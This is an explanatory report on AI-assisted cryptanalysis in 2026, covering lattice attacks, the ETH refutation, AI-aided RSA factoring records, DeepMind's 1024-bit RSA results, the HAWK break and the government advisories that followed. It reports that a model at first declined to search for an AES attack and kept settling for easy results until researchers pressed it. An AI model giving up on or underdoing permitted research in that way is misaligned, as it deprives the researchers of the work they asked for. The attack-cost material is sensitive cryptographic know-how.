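The designers reasoned that nobody knew how to use the pattern. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that the most practical attacks essentially ignore it and treat structured lattices as unstructured. Anthropic's main paper shows that the pattern helps an attacker who has a quantum computer, at least when the degree is extremely large.

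### Why the attack does not reach the standards

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out minor factors, as

n^(poly(k) log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For any fixed rank, this is n^O(log n), meaning that the exponent is at most a constant times the logarithm of n. Theorists call such a running time quasi-polynomial. In a polynomial running time the exponent is fixed. Here it rises, but slowly: when n goes from 256 to 65,536, its logarithm only doubles.

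This impressed theorists because cryptographers had expected the running time of quantum attacks on these lattices to grow more like an exponential. If two hypothetical attacks both took 2^64 steps at degree 256, one with exponential running time would take 2^128 steps at degree 512, while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps at degree n would take 2^81.

However, every version of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keeps n at 256, and the stronger versions add blocks instead. The three versions of ML-KEM have a rank, or number of blocks, of 2, 3 or 4, which gives 512, 768 or 1024 unknowns and explains the numbers in their names. The speedup applies as n grows, so moving to a stronger version gives the attacker none of it. Raising the rank also makes the new attack much harder. In an update to his post, Aaronson called this dependence on the rank the most important new piece of information (quoted in Tsai, 2026,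 *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

Before the papers came out, he had written that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all." That claim is defensible in theory, for a fixed rank and an ever larger degree, but it is misleading about the systems in use. His update was more careful about them. Ryan also covers FN-DSA, another lattice signature system from NIST, and notes that all the standardized lattice systems have fixed degrees of 256, 512 or 1024, far below what the attack requires.

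The formula n^(log n) is not enough to estimate the attack's running time, because it leaves out a constant and the effect of the rank, both of which multiply the exponent. Without them, n = 256 gives 2^64 steps, which a large computing project could manage. CIRG's members used AI models to help optimize the attack, then estimated how many operations it would need. Under assumptions that favor the attacker, they found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. They called the scale "galactic." The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

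ML-KEM-512 is meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher key is to guess, which takes up to 2^128 tries. An attacker would therefore do far better with the older methods, which are already infeasible.

Anthropic and its reviewers differed somewhat on whether the method could ever threaten real systems. According to Otto, the company had tested it and concluded that it could not. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon and left open whether they would make real systems easier to break. Ordinary improvements would not be nearly enough, since even a billionfold speedup would only bring 2^1000 down to about 2^970. But CIRG's caution seems wiser, because hardly anyone had expected an attack that scales this well.

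### What the reviewers recommended

The members of CIRG come from universities and companies and serve in a personal capacity. Several were well placed to judge these papers. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan and Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego did much of the early theoretical work on lattice cryptography. The group also includes an expert on RSA, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego, who worked on the 829-bit factoring record and on the 2012 study that found thousands of weak keys.

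The group is new, and Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found nothing on its website about how it chooses what to review or whether it has formal authority. Its influence so far comes from its members' reputation. Anyone can check their estimate against the published papers, and they went on to recommend more alternatives to their own designs. Both facts reduce the concern that people who had built lattice systems would play down an attack on them.

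CIRG's main advice was to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. It recommended that users of the current standards choose the highest security level each application can support, which in ML-KEM means the highest rank. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine systems based on different mathematics, and designs that let engineers quickly replace a system that fails.

CIRG's most pointed request was that NIST and other standards bodies prioritize additional public-key systems of diverse designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. NIST has already picked one backup, HQC, which does not use lattices. CIRG also urged the AI labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each.

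That last request matters for Anthropic's more reassuring results. The company reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considered these results, together with the three supporting papers, "meaningful evidence" that unstructured systems are secure. They are better evidence than most failed searches provide, because the company's models had just succeeded on a related problem, though how much better depends on how thoroughly the models searched.

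Anthropic drew the same distinction. The findings lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes, although it still ranks both among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Its confidence in unstructured lattices rose. Aaronson expects the field to fall back on them, despite their larger keys.

Ryan's advice to people who run systems that use ML-KEM was "Right now, do nothing." ML-KEM already protects connections in Chrome and Safari, messages in Signal and iMessage, and remote logins through OpenSSH, and he saw no reason to think that the new attack weakens any of them. An engineer who rushes to replace keys and makes a mistake is a greater danger. He did think that experts should reassess the standards' key strengths, which would take weeks or months. Aaronson added that systems apparently do not rely on these lattices alone.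 Web browsers usually pair them with an elliptic-curve system, so users would still have some protection if the lattice part failed, but only while elliptic curves remain secure.

RSA is more vulnerable than the lattice systems in this comparison. Published designs for running Shor's algorithm on a 2048-bit key need a few billion basic quantum operations, a ten-digit number, while the count for the new lattice attack has more than 302 digits. CIRG's reason for not delaying the transition was that breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

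The papers do not deal with factoring on ordinary computers, so they are not evidence that Anthropic's models tried to break RSA and failed. They also do not cover the separate weaknesses that the two companies confirmed on 5 December.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, a month before the lattice papers, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind many claims about what computers cannot do quickly. This sounded even more threatening than the lattice papers, but it does not establish that P equals NP or give a practical shortcut for every hard problem, as Popular AI (2026) explained the next day in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

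The hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each. The task is to find out whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. Cleverer methods had lowered the base of that exponential, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that there is a limit to this, meaning that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

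OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that beat every such limit. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

and call it "slightly subexponential." The word "slightly" is important. With a million variables, logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. A polynomial algorithm that took n³ steps would need only about 2^60.

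Even this small saving can't be achieved in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does anything except try every possibility. The version in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix, which achieves the best running time, still tries every possibility on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That threshold has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store a puzzle on which the algorithm would help.

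Factoring can be turned into a puzzle of this kind. The variables include the unknown binary digits of the two primes, and the conditions require the primes to multiply to the public number. For a 2048-bit key, each prime has 1024 unknown digits, and solving the puzzle by exhaustive search is no better than trying every candidate for one of the primes. The number field sieve is already far faster, needing roughly 2^117 steps by the formula given earlier.

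The new algorithm falls further behind the sieve as keys get longer. The exponent in the sieve's running time grows roughly as the cube root of the key's length, while the new algorithm's exponent grows almost in proportion to the length. Doubling a key from 1024 to 2048 bits raises the sieve's exponent by about a third and nearly doubles the new algorithm's. So the disproof of ETH does not help an attacker with factoring, even in theory. RSA's security never depended on ETH, and theorists had known subexponential methods for factoring for decades while they still believed ETH.

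Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the result far beyond 3SAT. They showed that an ordinary computation running in subexponential time can replace any process of guessing an answer and checking it. This includes factoring, since one can guess a prime and then divide. But the saving is just as tiny, so the comparison with the sieve doesn't change.

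Lattices are different because the best general attacks on them by ordinary computers take exponential time, so even a slight saving is new in theory. Nigel Smart, a cryptographer, used ChatGPT to derive a subexponential attack on some structured lattices and listed it as the author. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) states that the result depends on a theorem from other preprints, and that its thresholds are so "astronomical" that it would not beat existing attacks at any practical size. CIRG stressed that this work is separate from Anthropic's result. A reader who heard in late November that AI had found a subexponential attack that needs no quantum computer may have heard a true claim about lattices, not RSA.

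### P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues found that most of the theory built on ETH survives with small changes. They propose replacing ETH with a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. For 3SAT, this conjecture rules out any algorithm that takes 2^(n^c) steps, where c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every such c. Theorists had used ETH to show, for example, that finding a round trip through every point of a flat network takes about 2^√n steps. The 1990 conjecture gives a slightly weaker result, ruling out 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below one half.

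P versus NP is still open, and Brunner and colleagues begin their paper by assuming that P and NP are different. Even if they are, there is good reason to think that factoring is not among the hardest problems in NP. For example, if the question is whether a number has a prime factor below a million, a complete list of its prime factors quickly proves the answer, whether it is yes or no. For 3SAT, a setting that works proves a "yes", but nobody knows a way to give a short proof for every "no". If factoring were as hard as 3SAT, short proofs of "no" would exist for every problem in NP, which most theorists doubt. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not show that RSA is secure.

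The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, so it sounds closer to RSA, but it describes how many primes there are and doesn't identify the two that divide a particular key. Near 2^1024, the size of the primes in a 2048-bit key, about one number in 710 is prime. If the hypothesis is true, the best smooth estimate of the number of primes up to that size matches the true count in roughly the first half of its digits.

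In 1976 Gary Miller gave a fast test for whether a number is prime, and proved that it always works if a generalized form of the hypothesis is true. But such a test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors, which is why generating an RSA key is quick even though factoring its modulus is slow.

Programmers could use factoring methods that relied on the hypothesis before it was proved in November, because they could assume it was true and check the answer by multiplying the factors. Daniel Shanks devised such a method in 1971. If a generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, his method factors a number N in about N^(1/5) steps. For a 2048-bit key, that is around 2^410 steps, far more than the number field sieve needs.

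## What AI has publicly done against keys and ciphers

None of those theorems recovers an RSA key. But in September 2026, two engineers used AI to help factor two record-sized RSA numbers, both less than half the length of a 2048-bit key. Anyone with a computer can check their answers in a fraction of a second.

### Two factoring records in sixteen days

On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition, the company behind the AI coding agent Devin, posted a 130-digit number on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260." RSA-260 is a challenge number of 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits. The previous factoring record, at 829 bits, had stood since February 2020. Readers could confirm the result with one division, and by the next day Gudipati (2026) had entered the prime in an online catalog as *50286...78379 (130-digits)*.

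Lu disclosed in his technical account of 9 September that he had used AI. The method could not be determined from the digits alone. Lu had joked that he used pencil and paper, and Scientific American at first reported that he had apparently done without AI. According to kjfriedo's summary on the Czech site Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he used the number field sieve in an existing open-source program. Devin agents helped him rewrite the slow parts for GPUs (graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once), tune the settings and organize the runs.

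The sieve looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the public number. For the textbook key 3233, 57² is 3249, which leaves 16, and 16 is 4². So 3233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61. For a 260-digit number, such a pair is too hard to find by chance, so the program collects partial results, called relations, and solves a system of equations to combine some of them into two squares. Lu's run produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and a system with about 656 million rows.

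The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, or 13.5 GPU-years, over two weeks. More than three quarters of that went to collecting relations. Machines can do this part without waiting for one another, so it suits chips that would otherwise sit idle. Lu used such spare capacity, which would have cost about $414,000 at market prices.

The team that set the 829-bit record reported in 2020 that it had taken roughly 2,700 core-years, slightly less than the figure in Thomé's later talk. Thomé estimated that RSA-260 would take three times as much work, or about 8,100 core-years. By that estimate, each of Lu's GPUs did the work of some 600 processor cores. But GPUs cost far more than cores, and Lu put the real saving in the cost of collecting relations at about tenfold. He described the result as good engineering applied to a known algorithm, with no new mathematical attack on RSA.

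Stephen Weis of Anthropic, the engineer whose link had set off speculation about CIRG, factored the 896-bit challenge number on 19 September. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that these GPUs, too, were otherwise idle. Weis published both primes, of 135 digits each, in *RSA-896* (2026). Readers can do a partial check by hand: the primes end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391.

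An unofficial monitoring site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), lists a third number factored in 2026, the 895-bit RSA-270. It describes the run of records as "faster engineering, not a math break."

The GPU times support this. Weis's number took about 2.2 times as much GPU time to factor as Lu's, while the sieve's running-time formula predicts 2.6 times. Differences in chips and tuning could easily explain the gap. A fundamentally better algorithm would probably have made GPU time grow much more slowly than the formula predicts.

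AI contributed programming labor. Skilled people could have moved the sieve to GPUs without it, but for more than six years nobody had done so and set a record. Lu also had experience with computing-intensive searches. In 2019 he had found a factor of a number with more than 25 million digits, though that was a different kind of search.

The formula implies that a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as Weis's number, so factoring one would take roughly 900 GPU-years. Ten thousand GPUs would need about a month, at a cost of about $28 million at Lu's prices. This supports Weis's warning, reported by Ivezic, that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of GPUs.

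Factoring a 2048-bit key would take around a trillion GPU-years, so a million GPUs would need a million years. Reducing that to the computing time for RSA-260 would take about eleven more tenfold reductions like Lu's. Comparing RSA keys with cipher keys gives a similar gap. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook rates an 862-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 74-bit cipher key. RSA-2048 is usually rated at 112 bits, which makes it 2^38, or about 275 billion, times as strong.

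### DeepMind's work on 1024-bit keys

On 6 November, nine days before the first anonymous post, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, one concerning forged signatures and the other concerning factoring many keys together. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, noted that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

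The agents had expert guidance. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, the DeepMind researchers Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta led the project and worked with Heninger and Thomé of the 829-bit record team. Few people know more about factoring, so the results are weak evidence of what the agents could have found alone. But Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two of the agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed the bugs without human help.

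Forging a signature does not require the private key. With raw RSA, multiplying the signatures on 2 and 3 gives a valid signature on 6, a property that textbooks warn about. Someone who can get a device to sign many chosen numbers may therefore be able to produce a signature that the device never issued. Most systems make this harder by padding each message with fixed data before signing, because the product of two padded messages almost never has the right form.

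In 2007, researchers described a way to exploit raw RSA signatures, and in September 2026 an academic team reported using it against a 1024-bit key. Schneier on Security (2026) explained that the attack is somewhat faster than factoring, but that it took 1,380 core-years over five months and worked only on signatures without padding, whereas people generally use RSA with padding. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, named privacy services from Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets, but called the attack "not very practical yet."

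DeepMind's agents repeated the calculation with the same key and algorithm in 391 core-years, about 3.5 times less than the original calculation took. Most of that reduction came from better code. The run took 3.2 days instead of five months, largely because DeepMind could use up to 300,000 cores at once. DeepMind also used a software imitation of the signing device, whereas the academic team had attacked real hardware. Factoring the same key would have taken an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years.

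The weakness is in the padding. DeepMind found that padding stops protecting against this kind of forgery once the attacker controls about half of the signed block. For one common format, the threshold is 65 of the block's 128 bytes. An attacker often controls only a 32-byte hash, and for that case the agents found a new method that, by a theoretical estimate, is about 1,600 times better than the previous one. Nobody has yet run it on keys of a realistic size.

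Few systems are likely to be exposed. The target would need a 1024-bit key and would have to sign data prepared by outsiders. The attack as described does not work if the device computes the hash itself. In the version DeepMind ran, the device would also have to answer about four billion requests, which would take 46 days at a thousand signatures a second. Old signing hardware with a badly restricted interface might be vulnerable, but a bank's website would not be, because its key is longer and its server hashes what it signs.

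The forgery method also needs much more computation for longer keys. The amount grows according to the same kind of formula as the sieve's, with a constant of about 1.53 instead of 1.92. Scaling up from DeepMind's run, forging a signature from a 2048-bit key would take roughly 6 billion core-years, and the victim would first have to supply far more than four billion signatures. Thomé's warning about extrapolating such formulas beyond 1024 bits applies here too, but the estimate is far beyond what is practical.

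DeepMind's other finding is an algorithm that lets attackers reuse one large preparatory calculation to break many keys of the same length. According to Antipov, the preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and each further 1024-bit key then takes about one-thirtieth of that work. If so, breaking a hundred keys would take little more than four times as much work as breaking one. WATTBA measures the factor of 30 against earlier methods for batches of keys, which would mean the new algorithm requires even less work. Nobody has implemented the algorithm, so both estimates rest on a mathematical model.

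Unlike the September records, this is new mathematics about factoring, and AI agents found it. It could matter to owners of old equipment, because few 1024-bit keys are individually worth tens of millions of dollars, but thousands together might be. NIST no longer allows new signatures with such keys but still lets systems verify old ones. The algorithm doesn't make a single key cheaper to break, because the saving begins with the second one, so it gives no affordable way to break even one RSA-2048 key.

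### HAWK, a system that AI helped to sink

AI's greatest public success in cryptanalysis was against HAWK, a signature scheme that nobody was using yet. HAWK was one of nine candidates still under consideration for a US post-quantum signature standard, and the only one based on lattices, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*. It had survived two years of expert review when, on 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a much better attack.

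HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of working out how to turn one lattice to match another. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, which is a way of moving the lattice onto itself. Earlier research had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had left open whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The one researcher supervising the work, a theoretical computer scientist with no special expertise in lattices, mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

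Breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, was expected to take 2^64 operations. The new attack reduced this to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Birch describes this as the difference between an impractical attack and a few hours on one server. HAWK-256 was only a test version, though. Anthropic said larger keys remain impractical to attack but would have to double in size to regain the security their designers had intended. HAWK-1024 therefore offers roughly the security the designers had promised for HAWK-512.

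That was enough to rule out HAWK, whose main attraction was efficiency. Anthropic had privately told the designers about the finding in June. They confirmed it and, as Ivezic reports, withdrew the system the day after the finding became public.

Commentators disagreed about how original the attack was. Birch called it "genuinely new mathematics, found by a machine." Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that it "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and extends well-known tools. Both descriptions are defensible, since the symmetry was new and the methods for exploiting it were mostly old. Green's description is more worrying for other systems, because if familiar tools were enough to halve HAWK's strength, experts had missed an attack within their reach and may have missed similar ones elsewhere.

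The attack doesn't carry over to RSA, or even to other lattice systems, but it shows that one good idea can achieve a saving that decades of ordinary engineering would not. The same 67-million-fold saving on RSA-2048 would cut the computation from a trillion GPU-years to about 16,000, or around half a billion dollars a key. A large government could afford that for a certificate authority's key.

Finding such an idea for RSA should be harder. Mathematicians have been attacking RSA for 49 years and studying factoring for much longer, while HAWK's particular lattice had been public for only a few years.

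### A faster attack on a shortened cipher

Anthropic's second July result was about AES, the cipher that encrypts most web traffic once a browser and a website have agreed on a key. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles data in ten rounds. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview found a way to attack a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier method of its type.

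Even so, nobody could carry out the attack. According to Green, it requires 2^89 cipher operations, after the attacker has obtained the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages under the victim's key. At a trillion messages a second, collecting them would take about 1.3 trillion years. Green considered the result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and questioned whether the speedup was real, since it exists only on paper. But he found the technique interesting, and it is a mathematical idea that does not rely on faster chips.

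The model nearly didn't look for the attack, writing in early runs that nobody could improve on existing attacks against such a well-studied cipher. An Anthropic researcher told it to aim for something new, then intervened only three more times over the next three days, mainly to stop it from settling for easy results or switching to another cipher. The model then found the main idea, and had produced a billion tokens (fragments of text) by the time the attack reached its published form.

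This has some bearing on RSA. If a lab says its model looked for a factoring algorithm and found none, that result may depend on how long the model searched and whether anyone pressed it to continue after it first refused, so a failed search lasting one afternoon would mean very little.

Mythos Preview found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month checking it before they were convinced it was right. Green sees checking as the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. The HAWK attack was easier to check, since anyone could run the code and see it recover a key.

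Anthropic also described a preliminary attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack is just as easy to test. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed about 2^86 steps, while the new one recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company also had a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another cipher. Neither attack threatens the full cipher, but the LEA attack is a far bigger improvement than the AES result, which received most of the attention.

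None of this weakens RSA-2048. The security of AES and the other ciphers doesn't depend on factoring, and even a complete break of AES would leave RSA signatures secure.

### CryptanalysisBench

Companies choose which successes to announce, so individual results can make AI look more capable than it is. Benchmark results are harder to cherry-pick. Anthropic and academics at several universities built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces the benchmark paper's summary of how five models performed in July. The models were three from Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2, whose weights are public.

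The models succeeded in 65% to 86% of cases on systems with known practical breaks. These scores are the least informative, since a model may have read about the original attack during training. Other tasks used systems with no known practical break. Each model broke 6 to 12 of these at full strength, and 24 to 61 scaled-down variants. A third group contained systems in real use, and the summary lists no breaks for that group.

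The models also found flaws that the researchers believe were previously unknown. One lets an attacker recover keys from SpoC, an encryption scheme. Another is an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a public-key system. The error doesn't necessarily mean that KINDI is insecure, but users can no longer rely on the proof as a reason to trust it.

The full-strength breaks are the most relevant to the November rumor because they show that several models, including one anyone can download, could already defeat some real designs without a published attack to copy. But they can't be used to estimate the odds of a break in RSA, because competition entries include weak designs that few people examined closely, and breaking a dozen of them does not show that a model can improve on the number field sieve.

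Green still expects AI to find more openings in public-key systems than in ciphers such as AES. Designers deliberately make ciphers messy to leave little structure to exploit. A public-key system needs a neat mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and people have found only a handful of suitable problems. He argues that too few people have studied even the older ones, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists.

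Anthropic put more emphasis on the many less familiar ciphers in use, which have been studied less than they deserve and may have weaknesses that models will soon find. The public results so far fit that expectation better. A model cut the work needed to attack HAWK-256 by a factor of 67 million, while the largest demonstrated reduction for factoring a single, properly made RSA key is about tenfold.

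## What governments and the two companies have confirmed

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gave the first official response to the rumor on 30 November. It told Reuters that its cryptography experts were reviewing the RSA-2048 claim "intensively" and that it would offer no assessment until they had finished, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026).

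The BSI's decision to review the claim did not confirm it. Musk had just repeated the claim to millions of people, and an agency responsible for IT security would have looked into it whether or not its experts believed it. The BSI mentioned no document, briefing or test. Tangermann's headline that day was that the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked," but the BSI had given no such warning.

By 6 December the BSI had not announced a verdict on RSA-2048. On 3 December it recommended that companies and public bodies switch quickly to quantum-safe cryptography (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). Its tone was more urgent than in its mid-November annual report, *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), which described a transition lasting until 2035. But the US government had issued its own warning the day before the BSI's recommendation, which is enough to explain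 the change without any discovery about RSA.

### The American warnings of 2 December

The US warning came in two documents that seemed to conflict. One was an NSA press release addressed to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified and military information. The electronics trade site Design & Reuse reprinted it as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. The NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." It wrote that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information."

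The NSA has urged a move to post-quantum cryptography for years, but KIberblick's *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto* (2026), a German trade report, notes that no agency had previously cited existing results as a reason to hurry. Edoardo Persichetti, who studies mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning is "quite rare".

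The other document was a joint statement by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. In the version on the NSA's website, the three agencies confirmed the disclosures but judged that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Reuters could not immediately reconcile this assessment with the phrase "significant threat" in the press release, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

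The two differ less than they seem to. The press release counted quantum computers as part of the threat, and its readers have secrets they must protect for decades, so a threat can be significant to them without being immediate.

The three agencies also denied only that an attack was both immediate and widespread. Their wording leaves room for an attack that a few governments could afford today. Filippo Valsorda suggested this reading in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), where he said the phrase might mean that the attack is barely practical and that few organizations could pay for it. The wording would also fit an attack that nobody can carry out yet. The agencies called their view a "current assessment" and reached it in consultation with the companies that had reported the discoveries, so it was not an independent check on what those companies reported.

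At first it was unclear whether the discoveries were new. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning with the lattice papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noticed that the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and had left the lattice-based standards in its guidance unchanged, neither of which fit that connection. Three days later, the companies confirmed that the lattice papers were a separate matter.

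### What the NSA's advice implies about RSA

A technical advisory accompanied the press release. In it, the NSA named no broken algorithm but told organizations to search their systems for algorithms missing from both its current list of approved ones, CNSA 2.0, and the previous list, CNSA 1.0. Its examples, which Valsorda quotes, include the signature systems DSA and EdDSA and all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. They do not include RSA. The NSA advised at least 3072-bit RSA or P-384 for the root keys on which chains of certificates depend, and added in a footnote that some older systems might need 2048-bit RSA.

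This is why Valsorda considered the 256-bit curves "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" and RSA a possible stopgap. He assumed the attack ran on ordinary computers because a new quantum algorithm would pose no significant threat without big progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA had mentioned no such progress. The NSA also listed the discoveries alongside "existing concerns" about quantum computing, as if they were separate, which slightly supports his assumption. However, a quantum attack that needed a much smaller machine would also make the danger more immediate, and no official has revealed which kind of attack this is.

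KIberblick quotes Adam Back, who runs the bitcoin company Blockstream, as calling the inference about the curves "a reading comprehension mistake." Like Kobeissi, he objected that the NSA's rules had excluded those curves since 2016. Back has a stake in the answer, because bitcoin's signatures depend on a 256-bit curve, but he is right about the rules. Matishak and Martin also note that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

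KIberblick accepts that Back has a point but thinks he doesn't explain why eight competing companies endorsed the warning, or why the NSA now permits hybrid key agreement, which it had previously opposed. The most common hybrid pairs ML-KEM with X25519, a system built on a 256-bit curve. Permitting the hybrid suggests that the NSA is in a hurry, because the hybrid is the quickest option to deploy. But it isn't evidence about whether the curve is secure, since the hybrid remains secure as long as ML-KEM does, even if X25519 has failed completely.

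Back's objection also weakens the case that RSA is safe. The 2016 rules approved RSA keys of 3072 bits or more, so if the NSA simply carried over those rules, RSA's absence from the examples means as little as P-256's exclusion.

The advice on root keys is better evidence. An agency that knew of a practical attack on 3072-bit RSA would be unlikely to recommend that key size to the owners of its own government's classified systems. The evidence is weaker for 2048-bit keys, which the NSA allows only where old equipment offers no alternative. A 3072-bit key is about four million times harder to factor than a 2048-bit one, according to the number field sieve's formula, so a large enough advance could put 2048-bit keys at risk without threatening 3072-bit ones.

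### Britain, NIST and the eight companies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the same day as the NSA. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto quotes him as recommending "a measured approach" for most users, which suggests he did not think widespread break-ins at banking sites were imminent.

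"That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told the Financial Times, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. He too saw no immediate threat. By calling the discovery valid, he went further than the American agencies, which had reported that companies disclosed discoveries but had not explicitly vouched for the mathematics. But the NCSC had learned of the work in a briefing from the NSA, and Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had checked it themselves.

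Whitehouse's remark that the discovery concerned "other" algorithms in use may not rule out RSA. Constantin reports it directly after the companies' denial of any link to the lattice papers, so Whitehouse may have meant algorithms other than the lattice systems, and RSA could be one of them. In that case, only the Financial Times's two anonymous sources have explicitly said that RSA-2048 was unaffected.

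NIST posted a short statement late on 3 December. Soghoian (2026), a specialist in privacy and security, summarizes it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*: NIST had assessed the research reported by Anthropic, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and was reviewing whether its "quantum-vulnerable" standards were still adequate. Soghoian points out that the statement of confidence appears to concern only the published lattice work. The term "quantum-vulnerable" also doesn't show which systems are affected, because it covers RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves.

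Eight companies had backed the government's advice on 2 December: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. In a two-sentence statement, published as OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, they supported a faster move to NIST's standards and offered to help with it. They mentioned no discovery or threat, so the statement by itself shows only that they agreed with a policy. Google had already set itself a target of 2029 for the move.

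Matthew Prince, one of the signatories, is chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. He wrote: "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." KIberblick reports that Cloudflare had been briefed on something Prince considered a big deal but could not yet describe. According to Soghoian, Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves.

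This is the most worrying public remark about RSA from anyone known to have been briefed, but it is advice, not an account of what Prince knows. If he had told people to replace only one of the two systems, he would have revealed which one had the weakness. His company also sells security services, although a false alarm on this scale would hurt its reputation more than it could help its sales.

### The joint statement of 5 December

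On Saturday, 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement of their own. Each company posted it on its website, and OpenAI's copy reversed the order of the names. The main new fact in the statement was that the government's announcement of 2 December had referred to the two companies' discoveries. Until then, officials had spoken only of unnamed "companies."

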